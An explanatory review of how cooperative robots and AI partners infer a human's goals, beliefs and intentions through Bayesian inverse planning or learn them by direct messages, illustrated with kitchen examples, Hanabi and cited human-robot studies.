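# Inferring a Human Partner's Beliefs and Goals from Behaviour, or Communicating Them Directly, in Cooperative AI

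## What does a machine need to know about its human partner, and how can it find out?

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that studies machines working with people, or with other machines, towards goals they at least partly share. Often one person and one machine share a task, as when a robot holds the other end of a table, a program plays on a person's team in a card game, or an assistant acts on a typed request. What the machine should do depends on the person's internal state, which is what they want, believe, intend or prefer that others cannot observe directly. The machine can infer this state from what the person does, or the two can exchange messages.

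A kitchen example illustrates most of the difficulties. A robot is helping a person who is about to make either pancakes or muffins, and at the start the two are equally likely. The robot has to fetch the frying pan for pancakes or the muffin tin for muffins. To find out which it needs, it can watch the person work or ask.

### Goals, beliefs, intentions and preferences

The person's goal is the outcome they are working towards, which here may be pancakes. The goal matters most for this robot because it determines which tool to fetch.

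A belief is what an agent takes to be true of the world, rightly or wrongly. Suppose the person thinks the muffin tin is in the lower cupboard, but somebody has since moved it to the dishwasher. A robot that knows the person's goal but not their belief would expect them to walk to the dishwasher. Formally, a belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, so the person might assign most of the probability to the cupboard and a little to the dishwasher.

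An intention is what the person has settled on doing, such as melting butter on the left-hand burner next. Two cooks with the same goal can have different intentions, and a robot that predicts the wrong intention gets in the way. The philosopher Michael Bratman did much to separate intention from belief and desire, and AI's "belief-desire-intention" model of an agent is based on his 1987 book on practical reasoning.

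A preference is a ranking of outcomes, or of ways to reach them. For example, a person making pancakes could use either of two pans but prefers the light one. Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey that set out an agenda for the field, uses "preferences" to cover goals, values and desires as well.

According to the survey, a robot could in principle cooperate knowing only its partner's strategy, meaning how they would act in response to whatever happens, but it is unlikely to learn this from behaviour alone, because most games have far too many possible strategies and a strategy can't be observed. Agents often do better to learn the causes of behaviour. If someone rearranges the cupboards, a robot with a good estimate of the person's goal and beliefs can still predict where they will look, while one that has only memorised their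 Sunday routine cannot.

Two partners with no conflict over the best outcome can still miss it if one does not know what the other prefers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* illustrates this with a game in which two researchers each choose a problem to work on. One strictly prefers problem C, and the other is happy with either C or D as long as they work together. If both choose C, each scores 1. If the flexible researcher does not know the colleague's preference and picks D while the colleague picks C, the scores drop to 0 and 0.5.

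### Watching and asking

To infer the person's goal from behaviour, the robot works out which recipe would make their actions sensible, a method called inverse planning. The alternative is an explicit message, a signal whose only function is to convey information, such as the sentence "I'm making muffins", a button press or a hint in a game.

Messages can be very efficient. In the survey's example, two friends who want to meet do better to compare calendars than to guess separately when the other is free. Similarly, "Let's carry this box into the lounge" replaces a long series of instructions about individual movements. But asking also has limits beyond the interruption it causes. According to the survey, people probably cannot fully express their preferences about broad matters, and may not be conscious of some of them. Someone may not know how thick they like their pancakes, for example,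 until they see one.

Recent systems often combine inference from behaviour with direct communication. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a cooking robot whose user asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil. The robot judges pasta more likely than rice and fetches it. The user adds it to the pot, which supports the guess. Several pasta dishes are still possible, and the robot judges that the answer to a question would be worth the interruption, so it asks whether the user wants red or white sauce.

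*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) combines the two by starting with language and adding inference. A person gives an incomplete instruction, because saying everything takes effort, and the assistant has to fill the gaps from what it has seen the person do. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) studies inference from actions alone, but still presents it as a complement to speech that spares people from spelling out every step.

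### Hints, glances and pauses

Actions can convey information, as messages do. This is called implicit communication when the action also does part of the task, whether or not the actor meant to inform anyone. For example, a person who puts paper muffin cases on the counter is preparing to bake, and also gives the robot a strong clue about what they are baking.

Researchers disagree about where explicit communication ends and implicit communication begins. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024) compares their definitions. Some definitions go by intention, so that explicit communication is deliberate and implicit communication is inherent in behaviour. Others require an explicit signal to be unambiguous as well as deliberate. Facial expressions are hard to classify by intention because people change the intensity of their expressions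 when they know someone is watching. Campos and Adorno prefer to classify communication by whether the receiver gets the meaning directly or through subjective interpretation. Another option is to classify a signal by whether it carries out part of the task. A machine can apply this test without knowing what the person meant by the signal, though some cases remain hard to classify.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They work together to build five coloured stacks, each from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or use a scarce token to give a hint. The hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand.

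A hint in the card game Hanabi is an explicit message by any definition, but much of what it conveys is not in its literal content. In an example from Bard and colleagues, a player tells a teammate which of their cards is red. The teammate can infer that the red card is playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. Because the player named a colour rather than a number, the teammate may also infer that another of their cards is a 1 that is not playable. When a team has a convention, a shared rule that gives a signal extra meaning, the absence of that signal is also informative.

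Glances are hard to classify for a different reason. Campos and Adorno recount an experiment by Mutlu and colleagues in which a robot secretly chose an object and a person had to identify it with yes-or-no questions. In one condition the robot glanced at the object before answering, and when the robot was an android, people found the object faster and with fewer questions. A person's glance at the muffin tin helps them find it, whereas the robot's glance served only to inform. It was therefore a message, although it looked unintentional, and Campos and Adorno count gaze as implicit.

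Even doing nothing can carry information. In the card game The Mind, players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them in ascending order without taking turns, speaking or gesturing. You wait if you hold the 60 and the last card played was a 20. If your partner waits too, they probably do not hold the 25, and a low card becomes less likely with every further second.

Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, had 150 people play a two-player version with programmed partners. With the more sophisticated partners, the model that best fitted people's play was one in which players treat silence as evidence about the partner's lowest card. With a partner that acted at random or kept to a fixed tempo, a cruder model fitted better, in which people wait for about the same time whatever the cards. People also improved as they played.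 With a partner that used this kind of inference and adjusted its tempo, their error rate fell from 14.6% in the first third of their cards to 10.7% in the last. Leading language models' play also fitted the inference model, but Yang and colleagues found little sign that they adapted to a particular partner. Language models sometimes played each other, but people played only with programs, so the study does not show how two people would settle on a rhythm.

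In The Mind, waiting is part of the task, because a card played too early breaks the order. A machine can also pause purely for the effect on its partner. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (2014), Admoni, Dragan and colleagues had a robot hand coloured blocks to 32 people, who sorted them into a yellow box and a blue box. The robot suggested a box by turning its head towards it. In earlier attempts people had stared at the robot's hand and missed the head movement, so in half of the sessions the robot held the block about a second longer, until its head had turned. People then noticed the suggestion more often. They also followed it more often, even when it went against the block's main colour, and this held among those who had consciously noticed it. Each of the four conditions had only eight people, so the size of the effect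 is uncertain. The delay makes the handover clumsier and carries no information about the boxes, but it draws attention to the robot's suggestion, which puts it somewhere between an action and a message.

### What each partner can see

Both routes depend on observability, which is how much of the world, and of the partner's actions, an agent can see. Observability limits what the person can know about the kitchen. If someone moves the muffin tin while the person is out of the room, the person will go to the wrong cupboard, and the robot can predict this only if it keeps a record of the person's view separate from its own. Observability also limits what the robot can learn about the person. If the robot is in the pantry when the person takes out the muffin cases, it misses the best clue to what they plan to bake.

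When a robot misses an event, it can also misjudge what its partner believes about that event. In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) used a simulated restaurant kitchen where a person and a robot make soup without talking. The robot records where things are from what it sees, then filters that record through the person's field of view to estimate what the person believes. In one scene, the person sets a plate on a counter while the robot cannot see. The robot's record still places the plate in the person's hands, and the robot estimates that the person believes this too, even though the person put it down.

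To test such estimates, Kolb and Feigh paused the game every 30 seconds and asked participants, 30 of whom were included in the analysis, multiple-choice questions about the state of the kitchen. They expected accuracy to drop sharply when they restricted the robot's view, but found no significant drop. They credit their rules for reconciling conflicting observations. It may also have helped that the robot always had its partner's position, even when the partner was out of view. Even with the whole kitchen visible to the robot, its estimates matched, on average, only 55% to 75% of people's actual answers. People apparently did not always take in or remember what happened in front of them, so what a person could see is a fairly rough guide to what they believe.

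Sometimes a person and a machine see the same thing from different sides, as in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human-Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), where a robot working with a person on one construction has to infer the person's private target from their placements, removals and messages. A message can fill such gaps directly. For example, "I've put the plate down" lets the robot correct both its record of the plate and its estimate of the person's belief.

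### The assumption of a shared goal

In the kitchen the person gains nothing by saying "muffins" when they want pancakes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls this pure common interest, meaning that whatever makes one party better off also makes the other better off. The survey contrasts it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can announce that they will go straight, the other can pretend not to have heard, and both may end up ignoring whatever is said. Parties with a shared goal have little to gain by lying. But a shared goal is a substantial assumption about the machine as well as the person, because the survey treats pure common interest between them as the result of the machine having the preferences the human intends.

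A teammate can mislead for the good of the team. In a Hanabi move called the finesse, one player deliberately gives a hint that makes a teammate falsely believe a card is ready to play. A third player, whose turn comes in between, sees the mistake coming and reasons that the hint makes sense only if they hold the card that must be played first. They play it, and the team gets two cards down for one hint token.

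Honest error is a much bigger problem. The survey stresses that communication is not trivial even between parties with identical interests. Messages need common ground, the background knowledge that lets a listener interpret them. Without it, a robot told to "get the tin" might bring tomatoes when the person wanted something else. The person can also be sincere but wrong about where the pan is, or change their mind while making the batter.

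### Where the ideas come from

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists studied it in people well before engineers tried to build it. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have it. Children generally understand that other people want different things before they understand that other people can believe something false. Bard and colleagues give the everyday example of a driver who comes up behind stopped cars, cannot see why they have stopped, and infers that a pedestrian is crossing. Researchers now test language models on similar inferences. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) has models play Hanabi and explain why a teammate gave them a hint and how a teammate will interpret a hint they give.

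Computer scientists took up the problem in the 1980s, calling it plan recognition, and Henry Kautz gave it a formal theory in his 1987 doctoral thesis. This approach looks for goals that are logically consistent with the observed actions, which helps little when the person picks up a whisk and both possible recipes need one. Later work added probabilities, including a notable 2009 paper by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum that treated understanding actions as inverse planning.

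The idea that good partners often don't need to talk comes from research on teams. In the account Kolb and Feigh summarise, team members have a mental model of the task and of each teammate's knowledge and abilities, so they can anticipate what a teammate needs. When they suspect that a teammate misunderstands the situation, they change their own plans or speak up. Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah applied such models to human-robot teams in 2012.

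*Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025) applies the idea to a person and a robot carrying an object past an obstacle without speaking. Each push moves the object and shows which side the pusher favours. In a study with 24 people, a robot that took account of this second effect performed better with its partner than robots that did not, and people judged it more fluent and competent. Yang and Mavrogiannis still consider explicit messages highly relevant to teamwork, and describe implicit communication as a complement to them.

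## How does a machine infer a goal or a belief from actions?

In inverse planning, a machine observes a person's actions and works out which goals would have led them to choose those actions. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and finds actions to achieve it. The machine needs a list of candidate goals, a starting probability for each, and a human model, which is its assumption about how a person with a given goal and belief would act. After each action, it updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence.

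### Updating after each action

In the kitchen, the robot's list has two goals, pancakes and muffins, each with a probability of 1/2. The person then fetches milk. According to the robot's human model, they would do this with probability 0.8 if they were making pancakes and 0.4 if they were making muffins. Bayes' rule is:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot multiplies the two numbers on the right for each goal, then scales the results so they add to 1. Pancakes get 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 and muffins get 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. Dividing each by their total of 0.6 gives 2/3 for pancakes and 1/3 for muffins.

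Only the ratio between 0.8 and 0.4 affects this result. Fetching milk is twice as likely with pancakes as with muffins, so the odds of pancakes double, from 1:1 to 2:1. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 would give the same result. An action that is equally likely with both recipes, such as picking up a whisk, leaves the odds unchanged.

The new probabilities are the starting point for the next update. Suppose the person now takes out paper muffin cases, an action with probability 0.02 if they are making pancakes and 0.3 if muffins. The odds of pancakes fall from 2:1 to 2:15, a probability of about 0.12.

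The robot can also predict what the person will do next before it is sure of the recipe. Suppose that, just after the milk, the person would turn to the stove with probability 0.6 if making pancakes and 0.1 if making muffins. Weighting these by the robot's belief at that point gives 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.43. That may be enough reason for the robot to keep clear of the stove.

### Where the probabilities come from

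A robot could estimate numbers like 0.8 and 0.4 by recording many people cooking, but it might need new recordings for every kitchen. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) derived such numbers from the assumption that people plan roughly rationally, tending to choose actions that reach their goal efficiently. With this assumption and a map of the room, a machine can calculate how likely each action is even in a room where it has never watched anyone.

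The usual way to write "roughly rationally" is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | g) = exp(β × V(a, g)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′, g))

Here V(a, g) is the value of action a to someone with goal g. In a maze, it could be minus the distance the person would still have to travel after taking the action. The exponential function, exp, turns each value into a positive number, and dividing by the sum over every available action a′ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The person is most likely to choose the best action, and more likely to choose a slightly worse action than a much worse one.

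The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the person favours better actions. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. When β is large, the person almost always chooses the best one.

The kitchen numbers can come from this formula. Suppose the person can fetch either milk or butter, and β is 1. If milk is worth 1.39 more than butter for making pancakes, a pancake maker fetches milk with probability 0.8. If it is worth 0.41 less than butter for making muffins, a muffin maker fetches it with probability 0.4. Seeing the person fetch milk then raises the robot's belief in pancakes from 1/2 to 2/3. The size of this change depends partly on how rational the robot assumes the person to be. If it sets β to 2 with the same values, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.31, and its belief in pancakes rises to 0.75. With β at 0, its belief stays at 1/2. With a very large β, it becomes practically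 certain of pancakes, because a perfectly rational muffin maker would have fetched the butter.

β means little without the scale on which value is measured, because doubling all the values and halving β gives the same probabilities. A β from one study therefore can't be applied directly to another that measures value differently.

### Comparing the method with human judgement

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in a similar way. They showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three goals marked A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

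In some mazes, the shortest routes to A and B both went around a solid wall, and people rated the two goals about equally likely until the routes separated. In other mazes, the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went around this wall, people thought B was less likely, since a dot heading for B would probably have used the gap. Inverse planning captures this inference because the human model covers the actions a person could have taken as well as the one they took.

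The simplest version of inverse planning, in which the dot has one fixed goal, had a correlation of 0.82 with people's average ratings. A version in which the goal could change along the way reached 0.97, and a third, which allowed an errand on the way, such as posting a letter, reached 0.93. The paper opens with an example that the first two versions explain differently, in which a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back the other way. If her goal is fixed, the only explanation is that she acts erratically, which means a low β, whereas if goals can change, she may have changed her mind.

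A second experiment showed more clearly why the model should allow goals to change. Another 16 people saw a longer part of each path, then judged what the dot had been heading for at an earlier point. The fixed-goal version's correlation with their judgments fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal version's was still 0.95. A kitchen robot that assumes a fixed goal could keep fetching things for pancakes long after the person had switched to muffins.

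A much cruder rule, which used only the dot's latest move, did almost as well in the first experiment, with a correlation of 0.96. It failed mainly where the latest move suited both A and B but the earlier path favoured one. For example, after a dot had gone around a wall with a gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule made them about equally likely. Inverse planning may therefore add little when the latest action already reveals the goal. All these correlations measure agreement with human observers, so they are weaker evidence of how often a machine would identify a real person's goal.

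### Inferring a goal and a belief together

The calculations so far assume that the person knows where everything is. Suppose somebody moved the muffin tin from the lower cupboard to the dishwasher while the person was out. The person comes back and opens the lower cupboard. If the robot assumes they know where the tin is, opening that cupboard is an unlikely action for either recipe, and the robot learns nothing about the goal.

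The robot can instead consider combinations of a goal and a belief. The person was out of the room, so the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the possibility that they still think the tin is in the cupboard. The location of the tin makes no difference to someone making pancakes.

| Goal and belief | Before | Chance of opening the cupboard | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
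| Muffins, thinks the tin is in the cupboard | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Muffins, thinks the tin is in the dishwasher | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The probability the robot assigns to muffins rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The robot also learns that the person is probably looking in the wrong place, so it can get the tin from the dishwasher.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled this kind of joint inference about beliefs and desires. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, also included what a person sees. In their main example, a hungry student wants lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck, but there are only two parking spots. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around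 the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

Observers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck wasn't on campus that day. A method that only looks for goals among the objects present could not reach this conclusion. The 2017 model reaches it by applying Bayes' rule to the beliefs, desires, view and situation together:

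P(beliefs, desires, view, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | view, old belief) × P(view | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The last factor is the observer's starting assumption about what the student believes and wants and where things are. P(view | situation) describes what he can see from where he stands, which the model assumes is everything in his line of sight in any direction. The factor before it describes how he updates his belief after looking, also using Bayes' rule. The first factor is the Boltzmann model again, except that he now plans according to what he believes, which may be false. The model gives each step a small penalty, so a long walk past a good truck is evidence that he hoped for a better one.

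Baker and colleagues compared the model's inferences with the judgements of 16 people on 73 scenarios of this kind. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When they changed the model so that the student always knew which trucks were where, and so could never hold a false belief, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and to about zero for beliefs. They excluded five other scenarios because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent, so the results don't cover truly erratic behaviour.

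A simple rule based on the student's movements matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77. But Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights to people's answers to get this result, and the rule did worse on desires, at 0.62.

In a second experiment, participants knew the student's preferences but couldn't see where three food carts were, and had to infer the carts' locations from his path. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.91 with theirs. A robot could use the same reasoning to learn about places it can't see. For example, if a person looks in the pantry for milk and then goes straight to the shop, the milk has probably run out.

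### Tracking what the partner could have seen

Both examples depend on knowing what the person has had a chance to see. The joint model can infer a person's belief from their actions. A robot can also infer what a person probably believes from what was in their view, which is the method Kolb and Feigh used in their 2024 simulated restaurant kitchen.

At each update, the robot matches the objects it can see to the objects it remembers. It first matches those that have not moved, then pairs each remaining one with the nearest remembered object of the same kind. Some objects will have turned into others. For example, if a soup with two tomatoes and an onion appears, the robot removes those ingredients from its record. After these steps, it filters the record through the person's field of view.

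At each pause in the game, Kolb and Feigh asked participants two questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. As the previous section described, restricting the robot's view did not significantly reduce how well its estimates matched the answers.

That result is limited because Kolb and Feigh recorded each game once, then replayed it with 14 different settings for the robot's view, so the restrictions never affected how the robot played. Also, their estimates matched people's answers almost exactly as well as the true state of the kitchen did. People usually saw the relevant changes soon after they happened, so few of them had the kind of false belief the method was built to detect.

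Given the same record of the person's beliefs, the language model GPT-4 predicted their answers about as well as Kolb and Feigh's handwritten rules. It can also attempt questions for which nobody has written a rule.

In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) moved from a flat game board to a simulated three-dimensional house. While a person is out, someone moves most of the objects in the house. When the person comes back and walks through the rooms, a robot follows with a camera and depth sensor. The robot estimates which way the person is facing from their hips and shoulders, because it can't reliably read the direction of the head across a room. It then checks which objects the person could see without a wall in between. If it loses sight of the person, it works out a likely route and assumes they saw what was visible along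 it.

The robot's estimate of each object's location was on average about 36 centimetres from where the person believed it was. Errors in the simulator caused more than a third of this error. The true locations were much further from the person's beliefs, so here, unlike in the restaurant kitchen, tracking the person's view was clearly better than assuming they knew where everything was.

But Kolb and colleagues simulated the person as well as the house, so they had no real person to question. The simulated person noticed every object in view and matched it to memory in the same way as the robot. The test therefore left out the lapses of attention and memory that probably caused most of the errors in 2024. They also ran the system on a physical robot, but measured its accuracy only in simulation.

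Kolb and colleagues then used the estimates to decide what to tell the person. For nine activities, such as cooking or doing laundry, a language model had to pick out the objects that the person would need but had a false belief about. When it considered one object at a time and reasoned before answering, 77% of its choices were relevant, but it found only 41% of the objects it should have mentioned. When given the whole list at once, it found 86% of them, but only 56% of its choices were relevant. They preferred the first method because they expect people to dislike wrong suggestions more than missing ones.

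### Acting on an uncertain inference

A robot usually has to act before it is certain of its partner's goal. The simplest approach is to assume the most probable goal is the true one, and revise the plan when the evidence changes. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with 196 people, who worked with robots on a screen. The team had to visit five or six locations as quickly as possible. Either partner could complete some tasks alone, while others needed both. The partners could not exchange messages.

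Each participant clicked on their next task, and their character moved to it along a curved path. They worked with three robots. One kept to its original plan unless it became unworkable, one replanned after the person reached each task, and one tried to predict the person's next task while they were still moving. For half of the participants, this last robot used Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model, and so treated movement towards a task as evidence that the person was going there. For the other half, it received the person's choice as soon as they clicked.

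The inferring robot was wrong about the person's goal roughly 27% of the time, ranging from 15% to 41% depending on the layout. Teams still finished 0.47 seconds faster on average with it than with the robot that waited. People preferred it and rated it 0.91 points higher on a seven-point scale covering qualities such as trust and fluency. Liu and colleagues were surprised by how little harm its wrong predictions did. The robot also planned as if the person would act optimally after the current task. Liu and colleagues argue that this unrealistic assumption did limited harm because the robot adapted quickly whenever the person did something else.

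The robot that learned the choice immediately was 0.34 seconds faster than the inferring robot. This difference suggests roughly how much time a message would have saved in the game if it took no time or effort to send. The figure might be quite different elsewhere, because Liu and colleagues chose layouts in which they expected the waiting and predicting robots to perform very differently, and software drew the path that the robot had to interpret. Real people might move in ways that make their goal clearer or less clear.

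If a robot treats its best guess as true, it behaves the same whether it is 51% or 99% sure the goal is pancakes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a machine to plan using the probabilities of all the tasks the person might intend. Its input is the positions of both partners, the list of tasks already done, and the current probability that the person is heading for each remaining task. The machine can then choose an action that is useful whichever task the person has in mind, or wait until it knows more.

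The machine sees only where the person is, so it considers every move that could have taken them there. In this human model, a person usually makes the best move towards their task and otherwise picks a move at random, so unlike in the Boltzmann model, a small mistake is no more likely than a large one. When the person finishes a task, the machine discards the old evidence and simulates which task they will probably choose next. A second rationality parameter allows some of these choices to be random. Lin and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated partners to estimate the long-term value of each action, because there are far too many possible beliefs to calculate the best plan exactly.

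They tested it in a small maze with nine tasks. Each completed task added 100 points to the score, and each step subtracted 2. The table shows average scores for this method and for one that treats the most probable intention as true.

| Planning method | Told the intention | Infers it | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans over its whole belief | 776.07 | 775.21 | 773.42 |
| Treats the best guess as true | 768.74 | 763.13 | 754.47 |

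The best-guess machine scored 5.6 points higher when it was told the intention than when it had to infer it. The machine that plans for its own uncertainty gained less than one point, which is under half the penalty for a single step, so such a machine may have less to gain from asking. These are averages from one simulated maze, and Lin and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The simulated partners also behaved as the machine's human model assumed, which is about the best case for inference.

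A robot can also use what it infers to decide when to speak. Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a cooking robot that compares its own plan with the plan the user seems to be following. In one example, the best plan for making a salad has the user fetch a plate while the robot cuts the lettuce, but the user reaches for more lettuce. The robot generates the movements it would expect under each plan and compares them with what the user did. Each time it explains a plan, it also raises the probability that the user has that plan in mind, so its estimate of the user's plan depends on both its own messages and the user's actions.

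When the probability that the two plans agree falls below a threshold, the robot explains what it is doing and what it expects from the user. If the user still takes the lettuce first, the robot changes its own plan. In their user study, Gao and colleagues found that these explanations improved the team's performance and people's opinion of the robot. However, the robot assumes its own plan is right, and can't distinguish a user who has misunderstood the task from one who wants something different.

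### What the machine must know in advance

All the methods that infer a goal start with a list of possibilities. Participants in the maze study could see the three goals, Liu and colleagues' robot knew where every task was, and the 2025 method was given its nine tasks in advance. Gao and colleagues gave their robot a diagram of the ways to make the dish. Tracking a belief takes similar preparation. The household robot started with a map of the house and was notified whenever an object was added or removed.

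If the person's real goal is not on the robot's list, the robot can be wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the person is making waffles, but the robot knows only pancakes and muffins. It must still divide all its probability between those two, and the milk will raise its belief in pancakes to 2/3 as before. Adding "something else" to the list helps only if the robot can estimate roughly how likely each action is when the person is making something else.

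The human model also has to be built or learned, and a setting that works in one situation may not suit the next. In the first maze experiment, the changing-goal version fitted people's judgements best with β at 2. In the second, with the same mazes, the best value was 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest the difference may be because they had told the second group that scientists were unsure how the moving figures chose where to go, or because judging an earlier point in the path was harder. Bayes' rule can't correct a wrong human model. If the robot had the milk probabilities reversed, seeing the same carton of milk would lower its belief in pancakes to 1/3.

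## When does behaviour leave the internal state ambiguous?

A robot with a perfectly accurate human model can still watch someone for a long time and learn nothing about what they want. By Bayes' rule, each action multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the action's probabilities under them, so an action that is equally likely under both leaves the odds unchanged.

When an action fits both hypotheses equally well, such as picking up a whisk, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even a hundred such observations leave the odds unchanged. But weak evidence accumulates. With a ratio of 1.1, fifty independent observations multiply the odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

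Four things commonly put the ratio at or near 1: goals that begin with the same steps, false beliefs, actions the observer misses or misreads, and departures from rationality. Watching for longer helps with some of these much more than with others.

### Goals that begin in the same way

When two goals share a step, seeing that step can leave the person's goal ambiguous. Pancakes and muffins both start with a batter, and *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* gives the example of chairs and stools, which have similar assembly steps. A shared step can still carry some information. The robot in that paper stores several plans for each recipe, because people do things in different orders, and averages over them to get the probability of an action. Suppose half of all pancake makers heat the pan before mixing, while everyone who makes muffins mixes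 first. Seeing someone mix first then doubles the odds of muffins, even though both recipes need mixing.

While the plans call for the same actions, the robot can wait for the person to reach for the pan or the tin, as they eventually must. However, once the pan is on the stove, the robot can no longer help by fetching it. The robot can shorten the wait by steering the person towards a choice that reveals their plan, or by asking.

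Behaviour never distinguishes some goals, and often this does no harm. Whether the pancakes are for the cook or for a neighbour, the robot fetches the same pan. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a machine inferring preferences often doesn't need to find the true ones, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. The difference starts to matter when the task changes, for instance when someone has to carry the plate next door.

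### Sugar, or flour that has moved

The flour and the sugar were both in the left cupboard, but somebody has moved the flour to the right one. The person now opens the left cupboard. They may want sugar, or they may want flour and not know it was moved.

A pancake maker had little reason to open the cupboard in the muffin tin example, but here someone who wants sugar and someone who wants flour but has an outdated belief have equally good reason to open the same door. If each would open it with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the action gives no evidence for one explanation over the other.

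Knowing what the person saw can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the person is equally likely at the start to want sugar or flour, and someone who wants flour and knows it is on the right would open the left cupboard only by mistake, with probability 0.05.

| When the flour moved, the person | Chance that they still think it is on the left | Probability of sugar after they open the left cupboard |
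|---|---|---|
| was out | 1 | 0.50 |
| may or may not have seen it | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| watched | 0 | 0.95 |

The person does the same thing in all three rows. In the middle row, sugar gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and flour gets 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 0.24, so sugar's share of the total is about 65%.

Watching for longer also helps here. Someone who wanted sugar takes it and closes the door, while someone who wanted flour searches the shelf and tries another cupboard. A false belief about what is in a cupboard lasts only until the person looks inside, but people hold other beliefs for years without testing them. A cook who always buys the expensive vanilla may like the taste, or may wrongly believe that it keeps longer, and the robot could not work out which by watching the cook buy more of it.

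### Fixing one unknown to find the other

The kitchen case is an example of a general problem that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys across economics and machine learning. How likely someone is to take each action in each situation depends on what they value, what they believe each action leads to, and how heavily they discount the future. Many combinations of the three produce the same behaviour. With 10 situations and 3 possible actions, a complete description of the behaviour contains 20 free numbers, but a description of the values, beliefs and discounting behind it contains 321, by the survey's count. Recording the behaviour more precisely therefore cannot determine which combination produced it.

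The usual solution is to assume that one part of the internal state is known. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which an observer can estimate separately. In the kitchen example, this means assuming that everyone knows where the flour is. The robot would then be 95% sure that the person wanted sugar, even if they had been out of the house during the move.

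If the goal is known instead, behaviour can reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, who presumably serve to win the game. By assuming that goal and restricting the form the players' beliefs could take, researchers inferred from the direction of the serves how players thought each direction affected their chances.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the principle with an agent that chooses between two treatments and scores points for curing the patient. Treatment A works only on patients with a hidden condition, and treatment B works only on patients without it. An experimenter varies the probability that the condition is present and records the probability at which the agent switches treatments, where it must expect equally good results from both. If the agent switches at 0.6, then 0.6 times its estimate of A's cure rate equals 0.4 times its estimate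 of B's. It therefore believes that B's cure rate among patients without the condition is 1.5 times A's cure rate among patients with it.

This method can work because capable agents have a model of the world that an observer can infer. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the behaviour of any agent able to generalise over a wide enough range of long tasks encodes a model of its surroundings, though not that the agent uses that model in any particular way. But the experimenter in the treatment example had to change the world and see how the agent responded. Watching alone can leave much about an agent's beliefs uncertain, even when the observer knows its goal.

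*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI whose past results are fully on record. Treatment A succeeded for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The AI then meets patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a new level. The paper constructs two causal models that fit the record exactly but predict different results for these patients. In the first model, A succeeds for 20% of them and B for 80%. In the second, A succeeds for 80% and B for 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

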